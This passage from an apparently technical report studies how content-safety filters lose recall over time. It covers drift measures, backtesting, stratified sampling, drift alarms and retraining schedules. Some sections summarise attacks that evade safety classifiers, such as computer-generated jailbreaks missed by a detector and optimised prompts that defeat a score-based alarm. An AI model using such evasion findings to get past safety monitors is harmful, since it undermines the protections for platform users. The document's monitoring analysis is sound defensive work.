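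Data on spread are of little use without a good estimate of $R_{\text{new}}$, the filter's recall on texts that depend on something new. Suppose that half of the last month's attacks used templates that appeared after training. Under the model from the previous section, the detector must have caught about 89% of those attacks for overall recall to be 94.5%. A forecaster who predicted the templates' popularity perfectly but assumed that the detector would miss every attack using them would have predicted a loss of about 50 points instead of 5.

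Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it, but on Instagram, people changed their hashtags after a ban. A detector that attackers are trying to avoid would probably lose recall faster.

Their results may not extend to abrupt changes either. They tested the regularly retrained detector on two kinds of computer-generated attack that don't appear in the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Neither a curve fitted to existing templates nor a trend in past recall would have predicted recall this low.

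### Vocabulary overlap as a predictor

An operator might measure how much the vocabulary has changed instead of modelling individual words. Justen and colleagues found that the German newspaper comments became less similar as the time between them grew. But their similarity measure gives the same result whichever period comes first, so it can't explain why their filters did much worse on newer comments than on older ones.

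Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, tested whether vocabulary could predict a classifier's performance when no new labels are available. They used three datasets:

- tweets from 2014 to 2019, labelled as supporting or opposing gender equality
- tweets from 2013 to 2020, labelled as positive or negative
- Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018 with either one star or five.

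Classifiers were trained on each year and tested on every year, with the class mix held constant within each dataset, so changes in prevalence can't explain the macro F1 results. Those results were then compared with four measures of the training and test vocabularies.

They recommend the familiarity score, which divides the number of test words that also appear in the training data by the number that don't. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 different words and the test data contain 8,000, with 6,000 appearing in both. The familiarity score is 6,000 / 2,000, or 3. If the two datasets swapped roles, it would be 6,000 / 4,000, or 1.5, so the score depends on which dataset is used for training. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two datasets combined, would be 0.5 either way.

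The familiarity score correlated with macro F1 at 0.54 for gender equality, 0.49 for sentiment and 0.58 for book reviews, so it explains between a quarter and a third of the variance in performance. The Jaccard index did better on gender equality (0.73) and book reviews (0.66) but worse on sentiment (0.29). An operator couldn't have known in advance which measure would suit its data.

*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* covers more tasks. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on text from different periods and measured the vocabulary overlap between periods using the 10,000 most common words from each. The table compares how strongly overlap correlates with performance and how strongly the time gap correlates with performance loss.

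| Task | Correlation with vocabulary overlap | Correlation with time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Type of name in a tweet | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Type of scientific term in an abstract | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Conference that published an AI paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Three news tasks | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 0.14 | 0.30 |

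On every task, the time gap had the higher correlation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers measured each loss against a model trained in the test period, which removes differences in difficulty between periods. Still, vocabulary overlap and performance both fall with time, so they would be correlated even if new words did no harm. Neither study showed that overlap improves on a prediction made from the filter's age alone, which is the evidence needed to show that overlap is useful.

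The highest correlation with overlap also comes from a task whose class mix changed sharply. Republican politicians' tweets outnumbered Democrats' by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. Macro F1 depends on the class mix, so part of that correlation may not be due to vocabulary.

None of these tasks involves a safety filter, and vocabulary overlap is probably a poor guide to coded terms. In the two Twitter datasets that Alkhalifa and colleagues used, about 60% of the vocabulary in any year appeared in that year only. Many of those words were probably names or misspellings. Because a coded term is just one word, it would change a list of 10,000 common words by at most one entry, even if it came to account for 14% of harmful texts, as the largest term did in one of the previous section's examples. If the term were an old word with a new meaning, and the word was already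 on the list, the list would not change at all.

### Vocabulary measures against a no-change forecast

In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) ran a test that is more useful to an operator than a correlation because it measures how accurate predictions are. They trained classifiers to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, predicted each classifier's accuracy on other reviews, and compared the prediction errors with those of a forecast that accuracy wouldn't change.

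They measured three kinds of drift. Vocabulary drift is how unusual a review's words are compared with the training data. Structural drift is how unusual its sequences of parts of speech are. Semantic drift is how much its words have changed in meaning, judging by how a language model represents them. For each classifier, they used reviews from its own training period to learn how these measures relate to mistakes, then applied that relationship to reviews from other product categories or later years.

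The table shows the typical error of each prediction as a percentage of the no-change forecast's error. A prediction above 100% is less accurate than assuming no change.

| Basis of the prediction | Other product categories | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary drift | 52% | 106% |
| Structural drift | 91% | 146% |
| Semantic drift | 58% | 110% |
| All three | 52% | 85% |
| Distance between the classifier's own representations of the texts | 82% | 237% |

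Vocabulary drift halved the error when the topic changed but slightly increased it when only the year changed. This suggests that results on new topics are a poor guide to how well a measure will work over time. The distances in the last row were the best at ranking which reviews a classifier would get wrong but by far the worst at predicting its accuracy in later years, which is a concern for operators who use them to monitor their filters.

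Combining all three measures beat the no-change forecast, but there was very little change to predict. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points in later years, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points, so the no-change forecast was typically wrong by about 0.6 points and the combined forecast by about 0.5. If accuracy was around 95%, chance alone would typically move the difference between two test results by about 0.4 points.

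In *Predicting temporal performance drop of deployed production spoken language understanding models*, Do, Gaspers and colleagues studied a system whose performance varied more. They used German requests to a commercial voice assistant to try to predict how much a model's error rate would change over the next three weeks. Their predictors included the model's confidence and how much new requests differed from old ones.

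The average prediction was off by 0.9 points for music requests and 3 points for video requests. The actual changes for music ranged from about 2.9 points better to 2.8 points worse. The researchers also used the predictions to pick out models whose error rate would rise by no more than half a point. For music, 95% of their picks were correct, compared with 77% of random picks. For smart-home requests, only 63% were correct, compared with 79% of random picks. Small losses were hard to predict, which matters for safety filters because their first losses may well be small.

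Do and colleagues, like Chang and colleagues, needed text from the period they were predicting, so their methods estimate current performance without labels. An operator trying to forecast recall six months ahead doesn't have that text yet. Do and colleagues also used cross-validation, so their model could learn from later periods when predicting earlier ones.

### Extrapolating past recall

The simplest alternative to a diffusion forecast is to measure recall for a while and extrapolate the trend. Alkhalifa and colleagues conclude that results over a short period can show how well a classifier will last. Their experiments support part of this conclusion, since the classifiers that did best in their training year usually did best in other years too. An operator could use that finding to choose between filters.

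But they didn't extrapolate from a short period and score the result, and the rate of decline varied greatly between datasets. On the gender equality tweets, the best language model's score fell by more than 10% when the test data were five years newer, based on a single pair of years, 2014 and 2019. On the book reviews, performance stayed stable or rose as the time gap grew, probably because the vocabulary was shrinking. A decay rate measured on one platform may therefore be useless on another.

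Trends are also hard to measure. Even with perfect measurements, a straight line fitted to the first six months of the previous section's main example would miss most of the later decline, forecasting a recall of 0.79 at month 18 when the true value is 0.75. If the operator checked recall each month on 500 harmful texts, chance could move the forecast by about 10 percentage points either way. Averaging the monthly results and assuming no further change would give a typical error of 5.3 points, compared with 6.8 for the straight line.

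An operator with several past filters can do better. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) forecast a model's performance from the results of earlier models. They fit a simple regression using the dates of the training and test data, the gap between them and a measure of how much the data have changed. With 12 monthly filters and 12 monthly test sets, an operator would have 78 results where the test data were at least as recent as the filter's training data.

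Forecasting from the measured decay of past filters is the strongest alternative to a diffusion forecast. If past filters held their recall for six months and then declined, those results would show the delay without anyone counting words. They would also include losses that the diffusion model leaves out, such as those from new targets of abuse. The operator wouldn't need to estimate the share of harmful texts that depend on new terms or the filter's recall on those texts.

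### What word counts could add

A diffusion forecast can improve on the record of past filters only if it detects something unusual about the terms now spreading. It is most likely to help on a platform where a few terms dominate. Recall on such a platform depends on whether a very popular term appears, so the average of past filters is a poor guide. An operator who could see such a term rising would know which outcome to expect.

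Early counts fit both a small ceiling and a large one. The operator can also count only the terms that exist when it makes the forecast. The table below shows how this limits a long forecast. It uses the previous section's main example and assumes that the filter learned none of the terms that appeared in the six months before its training data ended. Under that assumption, recall is about 0.80 on the day the training data end.

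| Months after training data end | New-term share | Part of that share from terms already in use when training data ended | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 97% | 0.79 |
| 6 | 6% | 86% | 0.77 |
| 12 | 12% | 50% | 0.75 |

Word counts are most informative about the next three months, when recall falls by only about one point. After 12 months the loss is about five points, but half of the new-term share comes from terms that nobody had used at the time of the forecast. The operator has to forecast those from the average rate at which new terms appear. The most useful horizon may therefore be around six months, although a faster or slower adoption curve would change that.

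### A decisive backtest

A backtest applies a forecasting method to old data and checks it against what happened next. To decide whether word counts improve a recall forecast, an operator or researcher could run one like this:

1. Choose a past cut-off date. Freeze the filter, the word counts and the list of known coded terms as they stood on that date.
2. Using only those data, forecast recall 3, 6 and 12 months later at a fixed false positive rate, such as 2%. Give an 80% range for each forecast.
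3. Make three rival forecasts from the same data. The first assumes no change, the second continues a straight line through past recall, and the third uses a regression of recall on vocabulary overlap.
4. Label random samples of texts from the three later months and measure recall as in the time-ordered test described earlier.
5. Repeat with other cut-off dates and on other platforms.

The freeze has to be strict, because a glossary compiled later would reveal which terms succeeded. If the filter is a language model, its general training data must also end by the cut-off, or it may already recognize the later terms. For the overlap regression, the forecaster has to predict the overlap from how quickly it fell in the past, because the vocabulary of future texts isn't available at the cut-off.

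A simpler version of the diffusion model that uses the average inflow of new terms instead of individual curves would also be useful to include. If it did as well as the full model, the operator could stop fitting curves to words.

One can score each method by comparing its errors with those of the no-change forecast:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the method}}{\text{mean squared error of the no-change forecast}}.$$

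A perfect forecast compared with perfect measurements would have a skill of 1, and a method that does worse than assuming no change has a negative skill. About 80% of the measured results should also fall inside the 80% ranges. If two methods both achieve this, the one with narrower ranges is better.

Sample size would be a serious problem when checking forecasts at short horizons. If recall follows the table above and moderators measure it on 500 harmful texts each time, random measurement error would limit even a perfect forecast to an average skill of about 0.23 at three months, compared with 0.87 at 12 months. Measuring recall to within one percentage point would take more than 6,000 harmful texts, or over 120,000 randomly sampled texts if 5% are harmful.

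Using many cut-off dates reduces the effect of chance, but only partly, because the periods they cover overlap. Three years of monthly data allow about 25 cut-offs with a result 12 months later, but at most three separate 12-month periods. One big news event could affect a dozen of the results at once. The test therefore needs several platforms, preferably with different languages and topics.

None of the studies covered here ran this backtest or a close equivalent, though a platform may have done so privately. Researchers could try a small version with the data that Piet and colleagues collected. The archived vote counts still include the period before each template's busiest day, so they could restore the missing half of the curves. They could then freeze everything in, say, June 2023 and forecast the detector's recall for September and December. With 76 templates, ten months of data and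 simulated use, this would be a weak test, and it couldn't cover the 12-month horizon. But it would show whether a forecast based on early popularity beats a no-change forecast in one case.

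## Monitoring recall and deciding when to retrain

An operator that relies on a recall forecast has to keep checking it against labelled texts, and that takes many labels. To measure a recall near 0.80 to within 3 percentage points (a 95% interval), moderators need about 680 harmful texts:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.80 \times 0.20}{0.03^2} \approx 680.$$

If 1% of texts are harmful, an operator would have to label about 68,000 randomly drawn texts to find about 680 harmful ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 0.80 to 0.75, the operator needs even more harmful texts, about 1,100 from before the fall and another 1,100 from after it.

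Better sampling can reduce these numbers. Researchers have also built alarms that need no labels, but these mostly respond to changes other than a loss of recall, and they can fail to go off when recall drops. A forecast can help an operator decide when to pay for a careful measurement and when to retrain.

### Looking for misses among unflagged texts

Many operators have moderators review only the texts that the filter flags. Those labels can be used to measure the filter's precision, but not its recall, because nobody reviews the texts it missed. Adding user reports still overstates recall if users report only some of the misses. Suppose the invented newspaper filter catches 400 of 500 harmful comments and readers report 30 of the 100 it misses. Apparent recall would be 400 / 430, or 93%, while true recall is 80%. Now suppose a new coded term cuts true recall to 70%. If readers don't know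 the term either and report only 20 of the 150 misses, apparent recall would rise to 350 / 370, or 95%.

To measure recall, moderators have to label some of the texts that the filter let through. Misses are rare among these texts, so *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) recommends stratified sampling. The operator uses a classifier's scores to divide the unflagged texts into groups, has people label a random sample from each group, and weights each result by the size of its group. The table shows how this could work for the newspaper filter in a month with a million comments.

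| Group | Comments | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 59,000 | 1,000 | 678 | 40,000 |
| Unflagged, highest-scoring tenth | 94,100 | 2,000 | 149 | 7,000 |
| Unflagged, all others | 846,900 | 2,000 | 7 | 3,000 |

Estimated recall is 40,000 / 50,000, or 80%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 7,700 labels for the same precision, instead of 5,000. Pooling the two unflagged samples without the weights would raise the estimated share of unflagged comments that are harmful to 3.9% and lower estimated recall to 52%.

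A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people make the final decision about each text. In the table, each of the seven harmful comments in the last row stands for more than 400 others. Texts with new coded terms are likely to fall in that row, since a classifier that wasn't trained on those terms will tend to score the texts low.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, using a filter made of ten keywords. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but its recall was only 33%. An operator would need to label about 2,250 randomly drawn comments to estimate the toxic share of unflagged comments to within a fifth of its value. The best stratified design saved up to half of those labels. In practice, Wei and colleagues recommend dividing the comments into groups of equal size and labeling a small pilot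 sample from each to find where further labels would help most.

Pinterest has used a related method every day for more than a year to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples widely viewed and risky-looking items more often, then corrects for their higher chance of selection. Using risk scores to choose the sample yielded 6 to 11 times as many violating items for the same number of labels. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect a relative change in prevalence of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. An operator could apply the same sampling to unflagged texts to estimate a filter's recall.

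Pinterest can get so many labels because a language model provides them in less than 24 hours, whereas human reviewers need days or weeks. But when harmful texts are rare, small labelling errors greatly distort the estimate of recall. In the newspaper example, 1.06% of unflagged comments are harmful. A labeller with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would label 1.95% of them as harmful. The filter's recall would then appear to be 69% instead of 80%, even with an exact count of the harmful comments it caught.

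An operator can correct for such errors in the same way as for a model that separates coded uses of a word from innocent ones. To do so, the operator needs to know the labeller's error rates on the texts being labelled. A language model that doesn't recognise a coded term may label a harmful text as harmless for the same reason that the filter missed it, and the operator would then overestimate recall. Dobi and colleagues estimate the error rates by giving people a random part of each day's sample to label. For coded terms, those people need to know the current vocabulary.

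### Which of DriftGuard's monitors went off

With DriftGuard, Xin and colleagues tried to detect harmful drift with several monitors at once. The system compares a new batch of comments with a reference batch and updates the filter if any monitor passes its trigger. On later comments from Civil Comments, the monitors gave these results:

| What the monitor measures | Needs human labels? | Result | Triggered? |
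|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the batches in their use of short character sequences | No | 0.0775 | No |
| Change in the filter's average uncertainty | No | +0.0065 | No |
| Change in the average toxicity score | No | −0.0007 | No |
| Change in the share of comments flagged | No | −0.0011 | No |
| Change in the share of comments attacking an identity group | Yes | +0.0325 | Yes |
| Change in the average identity-attack rating | Yes | +0.0313 | Yes |
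| Change in missed toxic comments as a share of all comments | Yes | +0.0123 | Yes |

The overall text-drift score was far below its trigger of 0.30, while missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments. Xin and colleagues conclude that operators should watch for specific harms as well as general changes in the text. But the miss monitor compared the filter's decisions with human labels, and every other monitor that went off also relied on such labels, so an operator without them would have received no alert. Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed reviews or weaker signals instead of true labels in live use, but they didn't test how well the miss monitor would work with these substitutes.

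The miss monitor is also sensitive to prevalence. If half of the comments in both batches were toxic, a rise of 1.2 points corresponds to a fall in recall of about 2.5 points. If the reference batch had fewer toxic comments, recall may have fallen less or not at all. The monitor's 0.5-point trigger is also low. With two batches of 6,500 comments each, the size of the test set, random variation alone would exceed it about one time in eight.

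When a monitor went off, the system retrained the filter on 800 recent comments, giving priority to toxic comments the filter was likely to miss, harmless ones it was likely to flag, and uncertain cases. Recall rose from 0.845 to 0.878, compared with 0.850 after an update on 800 random comments, half of them toxic. The published scores imply that the false positive rate was about 21% before the update and 21–23% after it, so a looser threshold can explain only about one percentage point of the gain.

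Recall had barely fallen below its original target of 0.85, so this was an improvement rather than a recovery. The update on DynaHate, the collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers, had a larger effect, raising recall from 0.711 to 0.852, compared with 0.817 for the random update. The text-drift score was 0.28 there, again below its trigger, even though the dataset was completely different.

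### Watching the filter's scores

An operator can also monitor the scores a filter gives incoming texts. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. The alarm uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores. For example, if 90% of the early texts but only 60% of the recent ones scored below 0.2, the statistic would be at least 0.3.

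Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm went off after an average of 39.7 prompts of the new kind. In 86.8% of 800 runs, it went off only after the change and did not go off on a parallel stream without one.

In the "temporal" condition, one of the five, the new prompts are jailbreaks from public collections. Leong didn't sort them by date, so despite the condition's name they aren't necessarily newer than the filter's training data. The average delay in this condition ranged from 23.5 prompts for a small fine-tuned classifier to 42.4 for Llama Guard 3.

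These delays give little evidence of how quickly an operator would notice a loss of recall, because the stream switches from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Even a filter that recognised every harmful prompt would set off the alarm. Leong states that the test measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

The alarm is least useful when the filter gives harmful texts the same low scores as harmless ones. Leong tested this with 22 prompts whose wording an algorithm had optimised until one classifier scored them as safe. The alarm on that classifier's scores failed to detect the change in 38 of 40 runs. A coded term that a filter doesn't recognise would probably have the same effect.

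New terms also affect only a small part of the traffic. In simulations, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm became reliable only when about 20% of incoming texts were of the new kind. An alarm that adds up small deviations over time detected a share of 4%, but needed about 930 texts to do so. In the recall model's main example, texts with new terms make up 18% of harmful texts after two years. If 5% of all texts are harmful, these texts make up 0.9% of the traffic, well below the smallest share Leong tested.

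Leong also found that the alarm's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a more varied mix of harmless prompts. Recalibrating the alarm on similar traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. An operator could use such an alarm to decide when to label an extra sample, but the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that recall has not fallen.

### Decay caused by a new underlying model

A filter can lose recall even if nobody changes how they write. Some filters are small classifiers that take embeddings as input, the lists of numbers a larger language model uses to represent text. If a developer updates the larger model, the same text gets different numbers, and the small classifier may no longer label it correctly.

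Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a simple classifier on small Qwen models' embeddings of comments from the Civil Comments dataset, then altered the embeddings without changing the comments or retraining the classifier. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

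The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8, so an operator monitoring confidence could easily have missed the failure.

The experiment can't show how much damage a real update would do, because Sahoo and colleagues mostly added random noise to the embeddings instead of using two versions of a model. They list the size of real changes as unknown. Noise of size 0.02 would also rotate a typical embedding by about 30 degrees, rather than the roughly one degree they describe, because it applies separately to each of 896 dimensions. Its total length is therefore about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself.

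Still, the risk is easy to manage because the operator often knows in advance when an update is coming. Sahoo and colleagues advise retraining the classifier with every update. The operator should also run the old and new systems on the same labelled texts before switching, at the same false positive rate. A forecast based on the spread of words can't predict recall lost to an update, so the operator should restart it after each one.

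### Retraining on human labels or the filter's own

Labelling new training data can take longer than retraining. In the jailbreak study from the previous section, Piet and colleagues tried to avoid this step with self-labelling. Each week, their detector classified the new prompts, and they retrained it as if all its answers were correct.

This worked well when the detector started with a month of human-labelled data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, weekly self-labelling gave a recall of 99.7% over the test period, the same as weekly retraining with correct labels for every prompt. Without retraining, the detector's recall was 95.8%. In the last month of data, monthly self-labelling also reached 99.7%, so retraining more often brought no benefit.

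Self-labelling was much less effective when it started with only one week of human-labelled data. The table shows recall at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining | One month of initial labels | One week of initial labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Weekly, correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Weekly, self-labels | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Monthly, self-labels | Not reported | 95.6% |
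| Every two months, self-labels | Not reported | 95.5% |

After one week of initial data, monthly self-labelling was hardly better than never retraining the detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, all three self-labelling schedules did slightly worse than never retraining. These results come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Retraining on only the half of the prompts with the detector's least confident scores also did worse than using all of them, with recall at a 1% false positive rate of 97.8% instead of 99.8%. Xin and colleagues' filter improved more when they selected difficult comments, but they had correct labels for those comments. Piet and colleagues relied on the detector's own answers, which are probably least accurate on uncertain prompts.

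Self-labelling depends on gradual change, because a detector can learn a new jailbreak from its own labels only if it already recognises most examples. The detector missed most attacks of the two computer-generated kinds from the previous section, so it would have labelled those attacks as harmless. For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that combines a suspicious prompt with ten known harmful requests and checks whether a chatbot answers the requests. It caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, but on the main dataset it found only 81.5% of jailbreak attempts at a false positive rate of 1%.

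These results probably don't carry over to a filter with much lower recall. If a filter catches 80% of harmful texts, it labels the other 20% as harmless. In the recall model's main example, the filter misses 65% of harmful texts that depend on new terms. Retraining the filter on its own labels could teach it that those terms are harmless. An operator should have people label at least the texts with suspected new terms. The operator also can't use the filter's own labels to measure recall, because recall measured against them is always 100%.

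### Setting the retraining date

Operators often retrain when a drift alarm goes off. Regol and colleagues instead choose retraining dates that minimise the combined cost of retraining and of the model's errors. A simple version of this idea is easy to calculate. Suppose that recall falls by a share $g$ each month, the platform receives $H$ harmful texts a month, each additional miss costs $c$, and each retraining costs $K$. The cheapest interval between retrainings, in months, is

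$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{cHg}}.$$

If retraining costs $20,000, the platform receives 50,000 harmful texts a month and recall falls by 0.45 points a month, the best interval between retrainings is about 13 months if each miss costs $1 and about 6 months if each costs $5. These prices are invented, and it is much harder to put a price on a missed threat or an encouragement of suicide than on labels. Many operators will prefer to set a recall floor, the lowest recall they will accept.

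With a floor, the operator can set the date as follows:

1. Forecast recall for each month after the training data end, and take the lower end of the 80% range.
2. Subtract an allowance for a sudden event, based on past events.
3. Find the last month in which the result is still at or above the floor. The new filter has to be in use by then.
4. Subtract the time needed to collect labels, retrain, test and install the new filter. That is the latest date to start.

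Suppose the floor is 70% and the whole process takes two months. The operator has measured recall at 80% on 680 harmful texts. It expects recall to fall by 0.45 points a month, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points a month. The event allowance is 3 points, which in the recall model's main example would cover a new term that suddenly appears in about 7% of harmful texts.

| Months after training data end | Forecast recall | Lower end of 80% range | After event allowance |
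|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 76.5% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 74.8% | 71.8% |
| 8 | 76.4% | 73.6% | 70.6% |
| 9 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 69.9% |
| 12 | 74.6% | 71.0% | 68.0% |

The new filter has to be in use by month 8, so the operator must start work on it by month 6. Under the central forecast alone, recall wouldn't fall to the floor until month 22. If the new filter's training data end in month 6, it will be two months old when it goes into use and will reach the eight-month limit six months later. Faster labelling would therefore keep every filter in use for longer.

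The operator should correct the forecast whenever it measures recall again. Suppose that in month 6 it labels another 680 harmful texts and finds a recall of 73%, while the forecast was 77.3%. Neither figure is exact, so it can average them, giving each a weight of one divided by its variance:

$$\frac{77.3/1.95^2 + 73.0/1.70^2}{1/1.95^2 + 1/1.70^2} \approx 74.9\%.$$

Here 1.95 and 1.70 are the standard deviations of the forecast and the measurement, in percentage points. The lower end of the new 80% range is about 73.2%, or 70.2% after the event allowance. The margin would probably run out within a month, before the replacement is ready. Until it is, the operator could lower the filter's threshold and have moderators handle the extra false positives.

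Scheduled retraining can't protect against every event. An allowance of 7 points would cover the sudden news-driven term in the recall model's example, but the new filter would then have to be in use by month 2. With a two-month retraining process, the operator would have to retrain continuously. For events of that size, the operator needs a faster remedy, such as adding the term to a policy prompt or sending every text that contains it to a moderator.
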